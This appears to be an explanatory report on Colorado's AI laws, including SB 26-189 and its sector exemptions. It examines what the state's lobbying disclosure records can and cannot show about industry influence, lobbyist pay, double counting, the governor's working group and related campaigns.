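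HB26-1263 regulates chatbots open to the public. Healthier Colorado (2026), a health advocacy group, backed it in a press release, citing the bill's requirements that chatbots tell users they are talking to AI and respond safely when someone mentions suicide. The release is not testimony or a filing, and it gives no indication of what chatbot companies wanted.

### Did the sectors that asked for changes get them?

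SB 26-189 includes provisions written for several of the sectors that sought amendments in 2025. The law requires businesses to tell consumers when automated technology materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or insurance. After an unfavorable decision, consumers can ask to correct wrong data and have a person review the outcome. The table lists the SB25-318 filings alongside the special provisions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

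| Sector | Clients on SB25-318 | Provision in SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 11 amending, 5 monitoring | Organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are exempt from most duties |
| Insurers | 1 supporting, 3 amending, 6 monitoring | Insurers subject to an existing state law on their use of algorithms count as compliant |
| Banks and other lenders | 4 amending, 2 monitoring | A federal credit notice can also serve as the state notice |
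| Schools and colleges | 4 amending | Existing student-record procedures can meet the notice and review duties |

The health care exemption is broad, but health care providers qualify only if they operate from a location in Colorado. Hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use automated technology, and more detailed disclosures when it helps decide who gets financial assistance. Medical devices under federal oversight have a separate exemption. Neither hospitals nor insurers are exempt when they use automated technology to make employment decisions.

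Lenders got much less. A bank can avoid sending a second notice only if its federal notice contains everything the state requires. The bank must still let rejected applicants correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review.

The match between filings and provisions doesn't prove that lobbying caused the provisions. The filings show that a hospital wanted SB25-318 changed, but they don't record whether it asked for a HIPAA exemption, and they concern a bill that died a year earlier. Most insurers only monitored SB25-318, yet insurers received one of the most generous provisions in the final law. The Colorado Apartment Association sought amendments, but SB 26-189 still covers residential leases and has no special provision for landlords.

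There are other plausible explanations. Each of the four sectors was already subject to another law on privacy, credit, student records or insurance algorithms, and legislators may have wanted to avoid duplicate rules. They were also regulating AI in health coverage separately, through HB26-1139, which the same Senate committee heard later the same afternoon. Much of SB 26-189 came from a working group the governor convened, according to Colorado House Democrats (2026). Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) reported that the legislature had become warier of business regulation in general after a troubling report on the state's economy.

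The evidence of influence is better on liability, where the objection is on record. In August 2025, Rodriguez blamed the failure of his rewrite on large technology companies, which he said "don't like the liability". SB 26-189 divides fault between developers and users according to each party's share, and a developer is liable under that section only when a customer used its product as intended. Under its terms, the bill also creates no new joint and several liability.

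That is close to what the technology companies wanted, although the law also voids contract terms that would make one party cover liability for the other's discrimination. The evidence for what the companies wanted comes from Rodriguez's statement and news accounts of the negotiations, because their filings on SB25B-004 list only "amending" or "monitoring".

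## How much were the lobbyists paid, and what does the record leave out?

Colorado's filings cannot show how much a client spent on lobbying for or against a particular AI bill. Lobbyists report what each client paid them in a month and list the bills they worked on in a separate part of the form, with nothing connecting a payment to a bill. At best, the payments set an upper limit on what a client spent on registered lobbyists while a bill was active.

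### How lobbyists report their pay

A lobbyist enters one total for each client each month. The annual statement adds up those totals from July to June, so it contains no extra detail. SB 24-205 falls in fiscal year 2023–24, and HB25-1212 and SB25-318 fall in 2024–25. The August 2025 special session and SB 26-189 both fall in 2025–26, so only the monthly statements can separate them.

The month on a statement may not be the month the client paid. A contract counts as soon as both sides agree to it, and the Colorado Secretary of State lets lobbyists spread a lump sum over several months. Retainers, which are fixed regular fees, also don't reflect changes in effort. A client on a hypothetical $5,000 monthly retainer would pay the same in October, when the legislature is out of session, as in May, when it is voting on an AI bill.

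Many lobbyists also sell other services, such as public relations. The statute, as published by the Colorado Secretary of State, requires them to divide mixed payments and report only the lobbying share. But The Colorado Sun (2019) found that many reported everything a client paid them, while others left out the non-lobbying work. Two clients with identical contracts could therefore appear to pay different amounts.

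A salaried employee who lobbies full time reports their whole salary, while one with other duties estimates the share that went to lobbying, based on hours or a percentage. Professional lobbyists don't disclose their hours, so outsiders can't check the estimate. State departments disclose hours but not their employees' salaries, so no one can directly compare the Department of Law's effort on a bill with a trade association's.

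### Where to find the payments

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Information Marketplace* page describes separate tables for the different parts of the lobbying record:

| State table | Contents |
|---|---|
| Professional lobbyist bills | Lobbyist, client, bill, position and dates |
| Professional lobbyist income | Monthly lobbying income, by lobbyist |
| Professional lobbyist subcontractors | Lobbyist, client and the other lobbyist hired |
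| Professional lobbyist expenditures | Lobbyists' monthly expenses |
| Professional lobbyist clients | Each lobbyist's clients, with or without bills or payments |
| State lobbyists funds and hours | Departments' spending and hours |

Without the income table, the amounts individual clients paid are unknown for all three fiscal years from 2023–24 to 2025–26. These clients include TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports. The bill-level copies give positions but not pay, and the Colorado Secretary of State (2025) client list for 2024–25 has no pay column.

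The number of filing rows is no basis for an estimate either, because it depends largely on how many lobbyists a client's firms employ.

The expenditure table does contain some amounts for Google. In the Colorado Secretary of State (2025) file, which the office generated on April 29, 2025, lobbyist Ron Barnes reported these costs for Google "staff support time":

| Month in 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
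| January | $6,120.70 |
| February | $4,536.70 |
| March | $6,701.78 |
| April | $5,697.92 |
| May | $2,596.37 |
| **Total** | **$25,653.47** |

These amounts are expenses, not pay, and they leave out whatever Google paid its outside firm, RXN Group. They also can't be treated as the cost of lobbying on SB 24-205. About two-thirds of the money, $17,359.18, is for the months before legislators introduced the bill on April 10. Barnes is not among the lobbyists who filed for Google on the bill, so even the April and May amounts may have been for other work.

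### Why dividing a payment by the number of bills doesn't work

Suppose a client pays a lobbyist $6,000 in a month and the lobbyist lists 12 bills for that client. An equal split gives $500 per bill, but the true amount for any one bill could be anywhere from zero to $6,000, because the lobbyist may have spent the whole month on one bill and only monitored the other 11.

The equal split also assigns less to each bill when the lobbyist lists more bills. If the lobbyist adds 12 more to the client's watch list, the figure falls to $250 per bill, although the client pays the same and the lobbyist does almost nothing more. This would be a serious problem for SB25-318, which many clients were only monitoring.

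The calculation is even less useful for large trade associations. The Colorado Bankers Association and the Colorado Hospital Association, which both sought changes to SB 24-205, each registered more than 2,000 positions on bills in the 2024 session, according to Axios' *Capitol Pulse*. An average over that many positions would give a minor bill as much weight as one the association spent weeks negotiating.

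A more defensible method is to report everything the client paid in the months when it was lobbying on the bill and call the total a maximum. That maximum would be closest to the amount spent on the bill in August 2025, because the special session lasted only six days. Even then, a retainer would also cover the lobbyist's other work for the client that month, and work on a draft could have been done in an earlier month.

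### Subcontractors and the Trimpa Group

Three filers on SB 24-205 named the Trimpa Group, a lobbying firm, as their client. Under the statute, a firm that hires lobbyists to work for its own clients isn't the client, so the actual clients are probably missing from these entries.

The reporting instructions may explain the mistake. The Colorado Secretary of State tells a firm's employees to list the firm as the source of their income, and subcontractors to list the lobbyist who pays them. The three filers may have copied the same name into the list of bills, where the firm's client belongs. The Trimpa Group represented the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies on SB 24-205, but that doesn't show that the three filers worked for the association. If they were subcontractors, the state's subcontractor table should list the client.

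The 2024–25 client list has a similar entry for Mahamoud Ahmed, a lobbyist at Aponte Public Affairs, who lists the firm as a client alongside seven outside organizations. The firm separately lists most of those organizations, as well as Children's Hospital Colorado, which sought changes to SB25-318. If Ahmed reports his pay as coming from the firm, nobody can tell how much of it came from any one client.

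These arrangements can also lead to double counting. A firm reports the full amount a client pays, without deducting expenses such as the cost of other lobbyists. Its employees and subcontractors then report their share as their own income. The Colorado Sun found this duplication in 2019, along with some lobbyists who did not identify subcontract income as such.

The duplicates can be hard to remove. For example, Aligned Values ADvantage, a small lobbying firm, paid Angelique Espinoza and Debra Brown $2,000 each for "contract lobbying" in March 2025. The firm's only listed client in April 2025 was the COLOR Action Fund, which later supported SB25B-004. If the money came from the fund, and if the firm, Espinoza and Brown all reported it as income, adding up their filings would count the same $4,000 as $8,000.

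The firm had paid the same two people $1,643 each in February, but described those payments as distributions to partners. It entered both months' payments as expenses, although the form has a separate section for subcontractors, so someone who used only the subcontractor table to remove duplicates could miss these payments.

Money that companies give to trade associations is even harder to trace. An association's lobbyists don't have to report the dues it collects from members, even if the dues are for lobbying. Some other payments do appear in the filings. A lobbyist for Instacart reported a $5,000 sponsorship of TechNet in December 2022, and Barnes reported two of $1,000 each in 2023. The Colorado Secretary of State's file doesn't show what the sponsorships were for. TechNet's payments to its own lobbyists wouldn't show how much of the money came from Instacart, Google or OpenAI.

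### Statewide spending

Axios reported that Colorado lobbyists received a record $69.6 million in fiscal 2023–24, when the legislature considered SB 24-205. It cited a Denver Post analysis that found this was more than double the amount a decade earlier. The Post also found that lobbying income had risen by nearly 50% since Democrats took control of both the legislature and the governor's office.

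The total covers every subject, including air quality, housing and a special session on property taxes in November 2023, so AI's share is unknown. For comparison, the Colorado Oil and Gas Association and the environmental group Conservation Colorado each spent more than $100,000 on lobbying that year.

Axios does not say whether its $69.6 million total counts money twice when both a firm and its employees reported it. If it does, clients paid less than that. The growth over time is probably more reliable than the total, since any double counting is likely to affect every year.

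Fiscal 2023–24 is also the latest year with a readily available statewide total. Calculating one for 2024–25 or 2025–26 would require removing the duplicates from the state's income table and adding up the remaining entries.

### The governor's working group

The largest gap in the filings on SB 26-189 is probably the work done before the bill had a number. Much of the bill came from a working group that Governor Polis convened, but legislators didn't introduce it until May 1, 2026, 13 days before he signed it. A search for the bill's number would therefore miss most of the negotiation.

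Paid lobbyists still had to report any attempt to influence the governor or a legislator on the draft, but the law's list of covered officials doesn't include the governor's aides or private members of a working group. If one company persuaded another to accept a compromise, that would not count as lobbying unless it also asked the other company to take the message to a covered official.

Reports on unnumbered bills can also be vague. Under the Secretary of State's manual, lobbyists can use descriptions as broad as "Education funding ideas" to protect confidential discussions. A lobbyist could presumably enter "AI policy ideas" and would not have to amend that statement after learning the bill's number. To find such work, a reader would have to search the descriptions from before May 2026 rather than search by bill number.

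Colorado's open-records law may also provide information, because people can request emails and documents that state offices hold. But requesters need to know what to ask for, and their requests might not cover messages that group members sent only to each other.

### Public campaigns

The disclosure law can cover a paid campaign urging voters to call their legislators. It exempts an employee who makes only one such appeal a year to an organization's members. The media spending lobbyists report includes their employers' advertising related to lobbying, but not routine publications for members.

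The expenditure table has a yes-or-no field for media spending, but lobbyists don't use it consistently. The American Tort Reform Association marked "yes" for a $1,600 Facebook payment to oppose a bill in February 2020, but "no" for a $1,000 Facebook campaign against another bill in May 2021. Anyone looking for advertisements about AI bills would have to read the descriptions instead of relying on that field.

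Some filings list campaign costs without naming a bill. In January and February 2024, for example, a lobbyist for DoorDash reported about $38,000 in payments to two firms for a "Colorado Lobby Day". Other campaign work, such as RXN Group's press release on SB 24-205, may create no separate expense because the firm's staff can write and send a release as part of their ordinary work.

### Campaign donations

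Donations to candidates are also public, but they are in a different state database, called TRACER. The website #FollowtheMoneyCO makes that data easier to search. It covers contributions to legislative and statewide candidates, ballot-measure campaigns and super PACs, which raise money to influence elections independently of candidates.

A reader could compare the names of donors with the names of clients on an AI bill. A match would show that a client gave money to a legislator who voted on the bill, but not that it gave because of the bill. Matching names across the databases is also unreliable, since a company's employees may donate under their own names and lobbyists spell client names in different ways.

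Super PAC money can also be double-counted. A political group organized under section 527 of the federal tax code often passes money to an independent expenditure committee with the same name, so adding both groups' contributions would count that money twice. Adding a lobbying firm's income to its subcontractors' income creates the same problem.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, went to court over Colorado's AI law. A lawsuit can put pressure on legislators to change a law, but filing one isn't lobbying under the state's definition, because a judge is not a covered official. The statute also excludes lawyers who appear as counsel in a court case from its definition of a professional lobbyist.

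The main disclosure comes instead from the court's public file, which normally identifies the parties and their lawyers and contains their arguments. It gives far more information about what a company wants than a lobbyist filing that lists only "amending", but it usually doesn't show what the company paid its lawyers.

The exclusion covers only the court case. If xAI paid someone to urge legislators to repeal or replace the law while the case was pending, that person would still have to register and report xAI as a client. xAI was not a client on SB 24-205 when the legislature passed it in 2024, so a history based only on that bill's filings would leave the company out.
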